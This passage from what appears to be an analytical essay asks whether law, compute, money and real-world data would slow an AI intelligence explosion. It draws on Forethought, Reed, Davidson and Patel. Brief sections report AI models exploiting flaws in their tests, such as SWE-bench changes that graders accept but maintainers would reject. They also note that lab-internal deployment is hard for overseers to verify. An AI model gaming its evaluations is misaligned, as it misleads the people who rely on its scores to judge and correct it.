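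California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use, and how they review these assessments when deciding whether to use a model extensively inside the company. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use, normally every three months. If a generation of models took 30 days, a lab could develop three generations between one summary and the next.

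Most duties under the EU's AI Act begin when a developer puts a model on the market. The Act exempts earlier research, testing and development, but developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess risks from development as well as from use. It is therefore less clear how far the Act applies to a model that a company uses only for its own research.

OpenAI has separate documents for legal requirements and its voluntary commitments. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* depends on legal thresholds for training compute. The older Preparedness Framework is not tied to those thresholds and covers some practices that go beyond current law. OpenAI has also called for mandatory national safety requirements and promised to support state laws until Congress acts (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). For now, a lab that delays the internal use of a model does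 so mostly under its own policy, which it can rewrite.

### Limits that somebody has to keep up

The skeptics have in mind limits that would hold even if everyone forgot about AI, such as bank rules that stop software from opening an account. A waiting period is different because somebody has to propose it, decide which models it covers, check that labs obey it and defend it against people who want it gone. Without that effort, the research agents would keep working.

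Even good evidence that people can slow AI research by withholding permission would show only that institutions can slow growth inside a lab if they choose to, not that lack of standing slows it by default. Human code review falls between a deliberate limit and a default one. Software companies adopted it to catch mistakes, long before AI wrote much code. Like the bank's rules, it was not intended to slow AI research, though it now does. But a bank gains nothing from faster AI research, while a lab gains a great deal and can change its own procedures.

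Competition makes deliberate limits harder to maintain. Anthropic acknowledges that a pause by one lab would change which lab leads but accomplish much less than a joint pause. The company says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. But an agreement would have to specify what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides. Training runs are also far easier to hide than missile silos, and a developer that continued in secret could take the lead. Scientific American observes that rival companies and several governments would have to accept the same limits at the same time, and that no treaty requires them to.

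Gould and Bostock's figures give a rough idea of how far a lab would fall behind if it alone waited. In their model, a lab that waits 14 days before using each new model reaches superintelligence 37 days later than it otherwise would, so it would lose any shorter lead over an equally fast rival that didn't wait. With a 60-day wait, it would lose a lead of up to about four months.

Internal waits are also hard to check, because outsiders can see when a company releases a model but not when its research agents switch to new weights. Evaluators with the same access as employees might be able to find out, and Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with some.

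OpenAI also regards competition as a problem for labs acting alone. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI says its own pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and it proposes common thresholds at which every developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before going further. The plan does not specify the exact threshold. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom thought OpenAI's efforts in August looked genuine. But he said that how long they lasted would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify that a model is behaving as intended, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

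Amodei thinks competition can sometimes help. Many recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few recruits do this, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This may well spread practices that are easy to adopt, but it is less likely to spread a 75-day wait, since Anthropic itself has promised a wait less than a fifth as long.

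OpenAI paused twice without any agreement among its rivals, so competition does not always prevent a pause. But both pauses followed security failures that the company could hardly ignore, and neither lasted more than two weeks. A lab whose models were improving very fast without any such failure would have less reason to pause.

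## Chips, electricity and money as inputs from outside the lab

Even a lab that gave its AI agents every permission would have a limited number of chips. It buys or rents them from other companies, and it usually needs electricity from an outside supplier to run them. How much these suppliers can slow capability growth depends on how far AI can improve using only the hardware a lab already has.

### What a fixed stock of chips can do

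A large lab's chips could run the equivalent of millions of AI researchers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI can generate about 10<sup>13</sup> tokens, the word fragments that language models produce, each day. On one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a working day. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI will need no more computing power to run than today's models.

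These researchers would still have to test their ideas, and a chip that is running an AI researcher can't run an experiment at the same time. The two uses already compete for chips. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*).

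A lab that stopped adding chips would also lose part of its recent growth in effective compute. Forethought cites an estimate that effective compute has been growing tenfold a year, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that better software accounts for a threefold annual gain. With hardware frozen, software would have to improve about 2.1 times as fast (log 10 divided by log 3) to keep effective compute growing at the same rate. Some newer estimates of software progress are higher, which would make the gap smaller.

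### The compute bottleneck

Some skeptics think that AI researchers could not speed software up by very much on a fixed stock of chips. Machine learning is an experimental science, and past a certain point more ideas don't help if there are no chips to test them on. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) expresses this objection with a formula that economists use for factories and workers:

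Y = (αK<sup>ρ</sup> + (1−α)L<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>

Y is the speed of software progress, K is computing for experiments and L is research labour. All three equal 1 today. α is the weight of computing relative to labour, and ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. If ρ is negative, L<sup>ρ</sup> shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so only the computing term is left. With K fixed at 1, Y can never exceed α<sup>1/ρ</sup>. If α is 0.5, this ceiling is 2 when ρ is −1, and 32 when ρ is −0.2. If ρ is 0, there is no ceiling, and Y is √(KL) for the same α.

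| ρ | Speed with 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | No ceiling |

Near the ceiling, extra AI researchers no longer make up for ideas getting harder to find, so progress slows again. If ρ were −1, even unlimited researchers could not quite provide the 2.1-fold speed-up that a lab with frozen hardware would need.

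The ceiling also depends heavily on α, the weight on computing. Greenblatt's formula for software progress, which has no ceiling, uses a weight of 0.45. With that weight and a ρ of −0.2, the ceiling would be 54. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, put the weight at about two thirds, which lowers the ceiling to about 8. A large weight on computing matters even without a ceiling. Ho and Whitfill find that counting computing's contribution cuts the returns to research, r, about threefold, to below 1. Forethought's central estimate of r, 1.2, is already meant to count only the contribution of thinking, so this correction doesn't apply to it.

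People close to the labs disagree about how tight the bottleneck is. In spring 2026, Anthropic estimated that to double overall progress, AI would have to make its staff about ten times more productive than they then reported, or roughly 40 times as productive as they would be without AI. That estimate is close to what the formula gives when ρ is −1. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, guessed that a fivefold speed-up of labour would be enough. By October, METR thought that Anthropic's progress had doubled, while the staff's informal estimates of their speed-up averaged 12 times. This suggests that 40 was too high, although Anthropic had probably added a lot of computing for experiments in the meantime.

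### What four labs' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to try to measure how well labour can replace computing. They looked at what the labs did when computing became cheaper relative to researchers. A lab that can easily replace one with the other will buy far more computing per researcher, while a lab that needs the two in fixed proportions will hardly change the mix.

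They report the result as an elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1/(1−ρ). A ceiling exists if σ is below 1, but not if it is above 1. Their basic model gives a σ of 2.58, so a lab would use about six times as much computing per researcher if the relative price of computing halved. On this estimate, an explosion would be possible with a fixed stock of chips.

In their other model, the estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers without adding experiments achieves nothing. Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below 1, an explosion on fixed hardware requires improvements to get easier to find as software advances, which they consider fairly implausible.

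The two models disagree because the basic one counts raw calculations, while the other counts experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Raw calculations became much cheaper relative to wages, and the labs shifted their spending towards them, which suggests that calculations can replace labour. The largest training runs grew so fast that each experiment close to their size became more expensive relative to wages, but the labs still spent a growing share of their money on such experiments. That suggests labour can't replace them.

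Neither estimate deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most labs' research computing, so they assumed it was always a third as large as training computing. They acknowledge that this amounts to holding the number of large experiments constant, which could make the second estimate badly wrong. The ratio is also doubtful, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing differently, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is low enough to imply a ceiling.

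### Whether experiments have to be large

The disagreement between the two models raises the more useful question of whether experiments must grow along with the models they are meant to improve. If they needn't, better software eases the bottleneck by itself. Software that is twice as efficient lets a lab run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments of a given kind. K and L then both double, so Y doubles too, whatever the value of ρ.

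But if only experiments near the size of the largest training runs are informative, and those runs use all the computing a lab can spare, greater efficiency improves the models in both the experiments and the training runs by the same amount without letting the lab run more experiments. Forethought replies that software kept improving over the previous decade even though training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, which greatly reduced the number of experiments of that size the world could run.

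This is a good reply, but growth in training runs may be part of why software kept improving. Some methods, such as the transformer, bring large gains when a lab trains with a lot of computing and relatively small ones when it trains with little. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the formula C = min(A, T) · T, where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training computing. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms make no difference until the lab gets more chips. In that case hardware would limit growth even if every experiment were free.

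Forethought also doubts that estimates of ρ from the rest of the economy apply to AI research. The estimates range from −1.2 to −0.15, but they come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold. Over that range, different values of ρ give similar results. With α at 0.5, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by 33% if ρ is −1, by 40% if ρ is −0.2 and by 41% if ρ is 0. Someone who measured a speed-up of 38%, give or take a few points, could not tell whether the ceiling on the speed-up was twofold, 32-fold or infinite.

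The economic estimates also consider only the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer. Forethought mentions a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed that progress would be about six times as fast if everyone at a lab were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Cleverer researchers can stop bad experiments early, learn more from small ones, or find improvements that need no large experiments. Forethought's Tom Davidson thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, which would mean the bottleneck barely slows progress until late in an intelligence explosion. That may be a little optimistic, since with 1,000 times the labour, progress at −0.2 is a third as fast as at 0. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware.

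Since then, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) has tested how well AI models choose experiments. It gave 20 models eight open-ended research problems, with up to 40 hours of computing on a single chip for each attempt. The models could only propose experiments and interpret the results, while the same separate coding agent carried out every experiment. Human experts worked under the same rules. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, matching the top human attempts with 2.3 times less computing (margin of error 1.15 to 4.37).

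In the formula, getting 2.3 times as much from each hour of computing counts the same as having 2.3 times as many chips, so it would raise a ceiling of 32 to about 74. This advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025. But the models' final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration, so AI is improving more at reaching good results sooner than at reaching much better ones. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose problems that fit on one chip and give quick feedback. Their test is strong evidence that AI can save computing on small experiments, but it didn't test whether small experiments are enough.

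Chan and colleagues call the evidence on the compute bottleneck mixed. They say more data is needed to determine whether experiments must grow in proportion to training runs. Another recent economic model, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), leaves bottlenecks in both experiments and training to future research.

### Better chips and more chips

If software alone can't sustain an explosion, AI might still improve its own hardware. Forethought describes two ways. In the chip technology loop, AI does the semiconductor industry's research and design, and better chips allow better AI. In the chip production loop, AI and robots also mine the raw materials and build and run the factories, so the number of chips grows as well.

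Both loops are slower than the software loop. A manufacturer can sometimes start making a new chip design immediately, but printing enough of the chips to matter takes many months. Improvements to the machines that print them take longer, since someone has to build and install the new machines. Building a new factory takes years. If software efficiency doubled every two months, it would double 18 times while a company spent three years building a factory.

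Despite these delays, Forethought thinks the hardware loops are more likely to accelerate once AI does the work. In the past, each doubling of the resources devoted to hardware research produced roughly five doublings in computing per dollar. The figure for research thinking alone would be lower, because those resources included equipment, but Forethought still expects it to exceed one. In chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, so growth speeds up if the robots also improve at all. Scarce raw materials could prevent this, but innovation has so far more than made up for scarcity.

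| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Standing it requires | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model, less for fine-tuning | About 50% | The right to keep using existing chips and electricity | The AI company, or the cloud company that rents it chips |
| Chip technology | Months to adapt factories and many months to print chips | About 65% | Rights to designs, supply contracts, export licences | Chip designers such as NVIDIA, manufacturers such as TSMC, machine makers such as ASML, and their governments |
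| Chip production | Years to build factories | About 80% | Land, building permits, power connections, mining rights | Manufacturers, mining and construction companies, utilities, planning authorities and governments |

Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at about 75% for the software and chip technology loops together, and about 90% if chip production is included. These odds leave out regulation and conflict, so they assume that everyone involved cooperates, and the combination with the best odds needs the most cooperation. A software explosion could happen inside one American company, but better chips would also depend on firms in places such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Large-scale production might favour China and the Gulf states, which can expand industry quickly.

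The separation claim is therefore much weaker for hardware than for software. In Forethought's gradual scenario, improvements in software and chip technology aren't enough to accelerate progress. Progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and accelerates as AI takes over chip production as well. How soon it accelerates would depend partly on how quickly people issue permits, connect factories to the grid and sign supply contracts. AI could shorten some of these delays, for example by designing factories that are quicker to build, but the owners would still have to agree to build them.

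### Permits, power and export controls

A data centre needs land, planning permission and a connection to the grid. In the United States, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and projects worth about $85 billion over three years, according to figures from The Economist cited by Cunningham and colleagues. A council that blocks a data centre over noise or electricity bills can slow AI research without intending to.

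Anthropic says chip production, grid expansion, or a sudden shortage of chips or electricity might hold AI back even if the models could keep improving, though it considers a stall unlikely. It also expects that if AI systems come to build their successors by themselves, the pace of progress will depend entirely on how much computing power they have and how quickly they find ways to use it more efficiently. Better software can partly make up for a shortage of electricity, since a program that needs half the calculations uses roughly half the electricity. But the lab would still benefit from a second power line, which only a utility can provide.

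Export controls show that standing also depends on who is asked to recognize it. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to Chinese buyers, though it has changed the rules several times. A Chinese lab may be respected at home, well funded and staffed by excellent researchers, and still be unable to order chips that an American lab could easily order. In Searle's terms, the lab counts as a customer in some contexts but not for these chips, and giving its AI the right to sign contracts would not change that.

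### How revenue and investment buy computing

Better models bring in revenue and attract investors, and the money buys chips and data for the next model. In a model by Cunningham and colleagues, growth accelerates without outside help if the strengths of this loop and the software loop add up to more than 1.

Rough figures from Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the software loop was not strong enough by itself. It would reach a strength of 1 if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research about 15% more productive. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity while its models improved by 16 points, which is about 9% per point, so the strength was about 0.6. That is probably too high for the period as a whole, because the staff probably overestimated their gains. But Cunningham and colleagues think the return on each point has been rising recently.

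If the money loop adds 0.5, the total is 1.1 and growth accelerates. If slow adoption by customers cut the money loop to 0.2, the total would be 0.8 and growth would gradually slow. In this example, hospitals and banks that take years to adopt AI can turn an explosion into a slowdown, even though they have no say over what happens in the lab. If the software loop's strength rose above 1, slow adoption could no longer prevent an explosion, though it might still make it slower.

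The effect could be large even over two years. Todd estimated in spring 2026 that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. If two labs started equal and spent the same share of revenue on computing for experiments, but one's revenue grew threefold a year and the other's tenfold, the faster-growing lab would have about 11 times as much of this computing after two years. By Greenblatt's formula, its software would then improve about three times as fast as the other's with the same research labour.

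Adoption doesn't have to be broad to fund AI capability growth. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* points out that coding agents bring in enormous revenue and are also speeding up AI research. Software companies, which adopt AI quickly, can therefore pay for a lot of growth while more cautious industries wait. This weakens the argument of skeptics who infer slow capability growth from slow overall adoption.

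The supply of computing also limits what money can buy. The price of renting computing had historically fallen by about 30% a year, but it rose by 30% in the four months before Todd wrote. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew at an annual rate of 81-fold, a pace he thought it couldn't sustain because too little computing was available. A lab can get more chips by outbidding its rivals, but for the industry as a whole, the money loop eventually depends on manufacturers increasing production.

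### Confidence from outside

Cunningham and colleagues write that labs' budgets rest largely on investors' expectations instead of current revenue. This lets labs grow before the world has adopted their products, but it also makes them depend on what investors believe about the future.

The price investors will pay for a lab's shares can greatly affect how much computing power the lab can buy. Suppose a lab hopes to raise $80 billion by selling shares, but investors lose some confidence and pay a quarter less per share than it expected. The lab then gets $20 billion less for the same shares. That money could have rented more than a million H100s, a widely used NVIDIA chip, for a year at the $2 an hour per chip that Todd gives. Later changes in the share price don't reduce the money already raised, but they affect how cheaply the lab can raise more.

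### When the company's signature is enough

A defender of the separation claim can reply that none of this requires the AI itself to have institutional standing. The company sells the shares and orders the chips, and its models can run on those chips without having a bank account. This is correct as long as the company has credit, permits and willing suppliers. Under those conditions, software's inability to sign a contract is not a reason to expect AI to improve slowly.

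Capability growth can still depend on institutions, because they can refuse the company as well as the AI. Lenders may refuse to refinance the company's debts, a council may reject its data centre, or a government may stop its chip supplier from selling to it. In each case the lab gets less computing power, whatever the AI's own standing. The AI could speed up the company's side of the process by writing a better loan application or finding a cheaper site, but the bank, the council and the government would still decide in their own time.

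How soon research slows depends on which input the lab loses. Research stops at once without electricity. If the lab rents its chips, their owner can cut off access when the contract ends or if the lab doesn't pay its bills. A lab that loses its credit can keep working until its cash runs out. A lab that loses only its supply of new chips can keep using the ones it has, and a rejected building permit may make no difference for years.

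The reply is also weaker when a company has the standing it needs but still has to wait. TSMC can sign any contract it likes, but it will still need years to build a factory. That wait might hardly matter to a lab in the middle of a software explosion, with doublings every few weeks, but for a lab close to its compute ceiling it could determine how fast everything else moves.

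## Data and feedback that only the outside world can supply

A lab with all the chips, electricity and money it wants can still run short of training data. Its own work produces plenty of records of programming and machine-learning experiments, but hardly any of court trials, factory shifts or election campaigns. If AI can learn such work only by doing it, a court or company that keeps AI out also limits what AI can learn. Limits on access would then slow capability growth too, much as Chollet's view that intelligence depends on its situation would suggest.

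### Reed's argument

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, accepts that AI may soon do all of AI research, but doubts that superhuman ability at everything else would quickly follow. He doesn't expect AI systems shut inside a data centre to work out how to cure Alzheimer's disease or run a Fortune 500 company. His reasoning goes as follows:

1. Nobody gets good at most things without practice, and the same is true of AI.
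2. AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most things.
3. Models that learn more from each example won't solve this, because for most tasks the relevant data doesn't exist.
4. Simulations won't solve it either. A lab can't tell whether success in a simulation is real, and some data comes into existence only when people make choices in a market.
5. So for most work other than coding, the data will come only from using AI throughout the economy.

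Reed's evidence for the first step is how uneven AI's abilities are. A model can outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam without coming close to practising law, and can still lose at noughts and crosses. Labs now give models much of their practice in reinforcement learning environments, which are sets of automatically scored tasks. Mechanize, which builds these environments, says that one engineer spends a week on each to correct one failing in a leading model. If every skill takes a week of somebody's time, faster AI research may not also improve AI's other skills. Reed allows that the gains from this training may carry over to other skills better than he thinks, but he has seen no compelling evidence that they do.

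The second step depends on the difference between a record of a task and writing about the task. A code repository contains the work itself, so a model that learns to predict the next line is learning to program. For most other jobs, the internet contains advice, commentary and description. Reed compares training on this material to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. He guesses that if the internet had never existed, AI's progress in programming would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour, and he thinks most occupations are in that position now.

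The third step concerns sample efficiency, which is how little data a system needs to learn a new skill. If a lab has no relevant data, a model that learns a thousand times more from each example still learns nothing. But labs usually have some relevant data. One of Reed's examples is judging which of several drone designs would most help Ukraine's war effort. A lab may have no record of how those designs performed at the front, but it has textbooks on aerodynamics and published reports from the war. Reed thinks that current AI could help people design better drones faster. He doubts only that a future model could design a superior drone by itself, without advice from someone on the front line or the chance to see its first prototypes crash. His argument doesn't establish how much experience of this kind a very efficient learner would still need, which is the useful question.

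### Goodhart's law inside a lab

Reed's title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A lab needs some test to choose between versions of a model. The harder it works to raise the score, the more of the gain may come from exploiting flaws in the test. Reed points to SWE-bench, a test built from real software projects. The maintainers of those projects would reject almost half of the AI-written changes that automatic graders accept.

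The problem can get worse as models improve. Suppose a lab makes 1,000 candidate models, and each one's test score is its real skill plus a random error with the same standard deviation as real skill. The top scorer will be about 4.6 of those standard deviations above the average on the test but only about 2.3 above it in real skill, so half of its apparent lead is error. If the candidates in a later round differ only a third as much in real skill and the test is no more accurate, only about a tenth of the top scorer's apparent lead is real.

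Testing the winner again would expose random errors but not a blind spot that both tests share, which is the case Reed has in mind. He asks how a future Claude could tell, from a test of presidential ability alone, whether a new algorithm had made its successor better at becoming president. The isolated AI would appear to approach superintelligence while really getting better at its own tests.

### Preferences that nobody knows yet

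A sufficiently clever AI might try to avoid the problem by simulating voters and customers. Reed's answer, which he calls more speculative, comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, though Reed notes that Ludwig von Mises made the point first. Markets produce information as well as goods, because millions of people reveal what they want by what they do. If a restaurant adds an unfamiliar dish at $18, nobody knows how many people will order it, including the customers, who haven't seen the menu. A lab can't buy this information because it doesn't exist until the restaurant opens and people choose.

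Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed hold a related view, which they call the "big world hypothesis". According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, the hypothesis is that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so any approximation of it needs continual updating. They have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn from their own experience.

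But an experienced restaurateur can't know how the dish will sell either, and an AI needs only to guess better than its competitors. The restaurateur has, however, spent years making such guesses and seeing the results, which an AI in a data centre has not. This kind of experience probably matters most in politics and business, where success depends on how other people react. In engineering, an experiment can often supply the answer, though somebody still has to run it.

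### Learning on the job

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) described a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion", in which copies of a model do different jobs across the economy, learn from them as human employees do, and combine what they have learned. If 10,000 copies each worked for a month, the shared model would gain more than 800 years of experience. Patel thought such a system might become superintelligent quite rapidly without better algorithms. Unlike the software feedback loop, this process would stop if employers refused to let the copies do those jobs.

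It also requires continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from its work after release. Patel compares today's models to a line of saxophone students. Each gets one attempt, then writes instructions for the next student, who has never touched the instrument. No beginner will play well on the first try, however good the instructions become. Models can likewise leave each other notes, but the notes don't change their weights.

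A model learns quickly within a session from the text it is given, but making that learning last is hard. In June 2026, Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* explained that changing a model's weights takes far more examples than one user can supply. The coding tool Cursor has a model that learns from over 400 million requests a day, but it learns only which suggested edits programmers accept and can't learn how a particular company works.

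Patel describes two possible solutions. In on-policy self-distillation, a copy of the model spends, say, a week on a job, and the developer then trains the original to match that copy's predictions. Nobody has to score the work. In what he calls dreaming, a model builds a simulation of what it has seen and practises there. EfficientZero, a program that plays Atari games, already does something similar. After two hours with an unfamiliar game, it would probably beat a human beginner with the same amount of practice, because it plays dozens of imagined games for every step in the real one. Patel calls dreaming more speculative, since the world is much harder to imitate than a game.

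The need for such methods depends on how inefficiently models learn from data now. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens of language before adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. A model trained on 100 trillion tokens sees 500,000 times as much language as that person. Making models larger won't close the gap. Using constants from a well-known study of how models scale, Dwarkesh Patel calculates that even an infinitely large model would still need about a tenth of the data to get the same result.

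The comparison may be unfair to AI. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* objects that people don't really learn to drive in thirty hours, because they have already spent about two decades learning about the world. Patel answers this kind of objection by saying that even if those years count, self-driving cars have needed at least a thousand times as much data as a teenager. A gap that large would still matter for any job in which experience is scarce.

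### What deployment would require

Patel also explains why some tasks are hard to learn even when success is easy to check. A model learns best when thousands of copies can attempt the same task from the same starting point, and he calls such tasks "grindable". Anyone can check whether an online order went through, but Amazon won't let a thousand agents practise on its checkout. A lab can get round this by building a copy of the website, but it can't do the same for a court case or an election, where one attempt may take years and nobody can rerun it with a single decision changed.

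If models learned mainly from real work, labs would need many customers to let models train on their work. Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, from August 2026, expects labs to offer discounts to companies that allow this, and perhaps to keep the best models from companies that refuse. Labs would also lose more by keeping a model secret. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 but released it only in June, so in Dwarkesh Patel's view it would have lost four months of learning from customers.

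AI systems would eventually learn less from each additional deployment. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) expected the first thousand copies of a model working as consultants to learn a great deal each, and the next thousand less. He doubted that the millionth would see something important that the other 999,999 had missed. So access to a few willing firms in each industry, rather than the whole economy, might be enough for a model to learn common tasks, though not skills specific to one workplace.

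Some people close to the labs expected continual learning to arrive sooner than Patel did. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Amodei thought it might be easier than it seems, and that the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfactory solution in 2026. In August 2026, Patel still described it as something to come. In a reply reproduced in thezvi's *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that automated coding would speed up algorithmic research, so an advance that seemed likely in 2032 might arrive by the end of 2028. In that case, outside experience would matter less for inventing the learning method than for using it.

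### Davidson's reply

Tom Davidson develops that idea in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). He agrees that today's algorithms would need an enormous amount of data to learn every job. But labs plan to automate AI research first and have the automated researchers invent a new algorithm that learns as efficiently as a person.

Davidson thinks labs have nearly everything they need for AI research itself. If a model does some part of the research badly, the lab can watch it fail, write better examples and design new exercises, because the work happens inside the lab. He is less confident about how labs will reach full automation. They have abundant data on coding but much less on research taste, the judgement about which ideas are worth trying. A shortage of data could therefore significantly delay full automation, but he claims it won't stop the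 explosion once AI can do the research.

He next distinguishes a trained network from the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess is bad at Go, but the algorithm behind AlphaZero can master both. Researchers developed the transformer for text, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved for life on the savannah, but people can also use it to learn string theory. On this view, Reed is right that skills transfer poorly, but a lab needs only its method of learning to transfer.

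A lab could test for this by developing a learning method on mathematics and coding, then measuring how fast it learns something quite different, such as specialist accounting software, a large online game or an old government computer system. The lab would keep the methods that transfer best and also try them on a few real tasks. Reed anticipates this kind of reply and doubts that researchers in a data centre could judge a learning algorithm without a properly diverse set of real problems.

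Davidson has the stronger argument on diversity, since digital tasks vary a great deal and a lab can hold some back as a fresh test. But a model can restart most digital tasks and quickly get a fairly clear result, which isn't true of elections. An algorithm that passes every such test might still learn poorly from one confusing, year-long campaign. The lab could include slower, messier work, such as managing its own long research projects, but it would then have to wait for the results.

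Even a very efficient learner would need some examples of each job. Davidson calculates that if 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore head cameras, they would record about 300 years of experience in four months. He guesses that in competitive industries, AI would learn to do most work within a year of the software explosion.

Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports Reed's doubts about a similar scheme. Even if every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wore a camera and narrated the job, Reed expects that a lab would need months of recordings to begin, that the first attempt would fail, and that learning to use such data would take longer still. He thinks delays like these could add several years. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for leading labs, told Transformer that recordings of experts at work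 are probably too unstructured for current methods. The remaining disagreement between Reed and Davidson is mostly about whether the wait would be months or years.

### Two slowdowns that Davidson concedes

Davidson accepts that two shortages of data would slow a software explosion. The first is a shortage of human writing about new AI methods. Models get much of their skill at AI research from what people have written about it. They learned how the transformer works from millions of blog posts, tutorials and pieces of code, as well as the original paper. When AI invents a replacement, there will be no such body of material about it, so AI may match people at the old methods but fall behind them at the new ones. Davidson calls this disadvantage a "paradigm tax".

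When little has been written about a new technique, a lab can have AI write many worked examples for the model to train on, but this takes time and computing, and models often learn less from AI-written text than from human text. The lab could also improve the model's sample efficiency, so that it can learn the technique from a few papers. Or the lab could avoid unfamiliar techniques, which would leave good ideas unused.

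The second slowdown comes when AI surpasses the quality of human-made data. Labs now improve training data by drawing on human expertise. OpenAI, for example, reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers to build financial models for its AI to learn from. Once AI is better than the bankers, their examples will no longer help it improve. AI must then create better examples than any it has seen, perhaps by thinking about each one for much longer. Davidson believes this is possible because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it. Human experts, for example, already write exercises that they couldn't do themselves.

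Davidson argues that neither slowdown would stop progress from accelerating, because each makes every later step harder by about the same amount. Suppose AI would take four months to get from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If everything takes 50% longer, the first step takes six months and the second takes six weeks, which is still much shorter. He would be surprised if the two slowdowns together more than doubled the length of the explosion.

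This depends on the handicap staying constant. In the growth equation with r = 1.2 and λ = 1, each doubling of software efficiency takes about 89% as long as the last. If the handicap grew by more than about 12% with each doubling, each doubling would take longer than the last. That could happen if each new set of techniques moved further from anything people had written about, or if AI's examples became harder to check as the examples got better. The handicap could also shrink. Davidson notes that labs may already be losing some speed each year as they approach the human level. If so, the loss would end once they passed that level, and growth would accelerate more than he expects. Nobody has measured whether the handicap grows or shrinks.

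Davidson is more concerned that some better algorithms help only in training runs with more computing and data. If progress were half as fast without larger runs, r would fall from 1.2 to 0.6 and the explosion would fizzle out. He classes this as a shortage of computing, since a lab with a fixed stock of chips couldn't use much more data anyway.

### Three skills compared

Reed and Davidson are easiest to compare on particular skills.

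| Skill | Where the feedback comes from | How long feedback takes | Whose consent it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving a training algorithm | Test scores, prediction errors on unseen text, computing time used | Hours for a small experiment, about three months for a large model | The lab's |
| Proving a theorem | A program that checks each step of the proof | Usually minutes | Whoever runs the computers |
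| Winning an election | Voters | Months or years | A candidate, campaign staff and voters |

Patel argues in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that good measures of training algorithms already exist. They include how well a model predicts text that its developers kept out of training, how quickly it masters a video game it has never seen, and how many open problems in mathematics it can solve. These measures don't assume any particular kind of AI. Patel was responding to Cindy Wu, who had written that most of the work is choosing a measure that models can't game. Some evidence supports her, since METR's staff found that none of the evaluations models designed for them were useful. But people can keep choosing the measures for a while, and the lab doesn't need outsiders' consent to use them.

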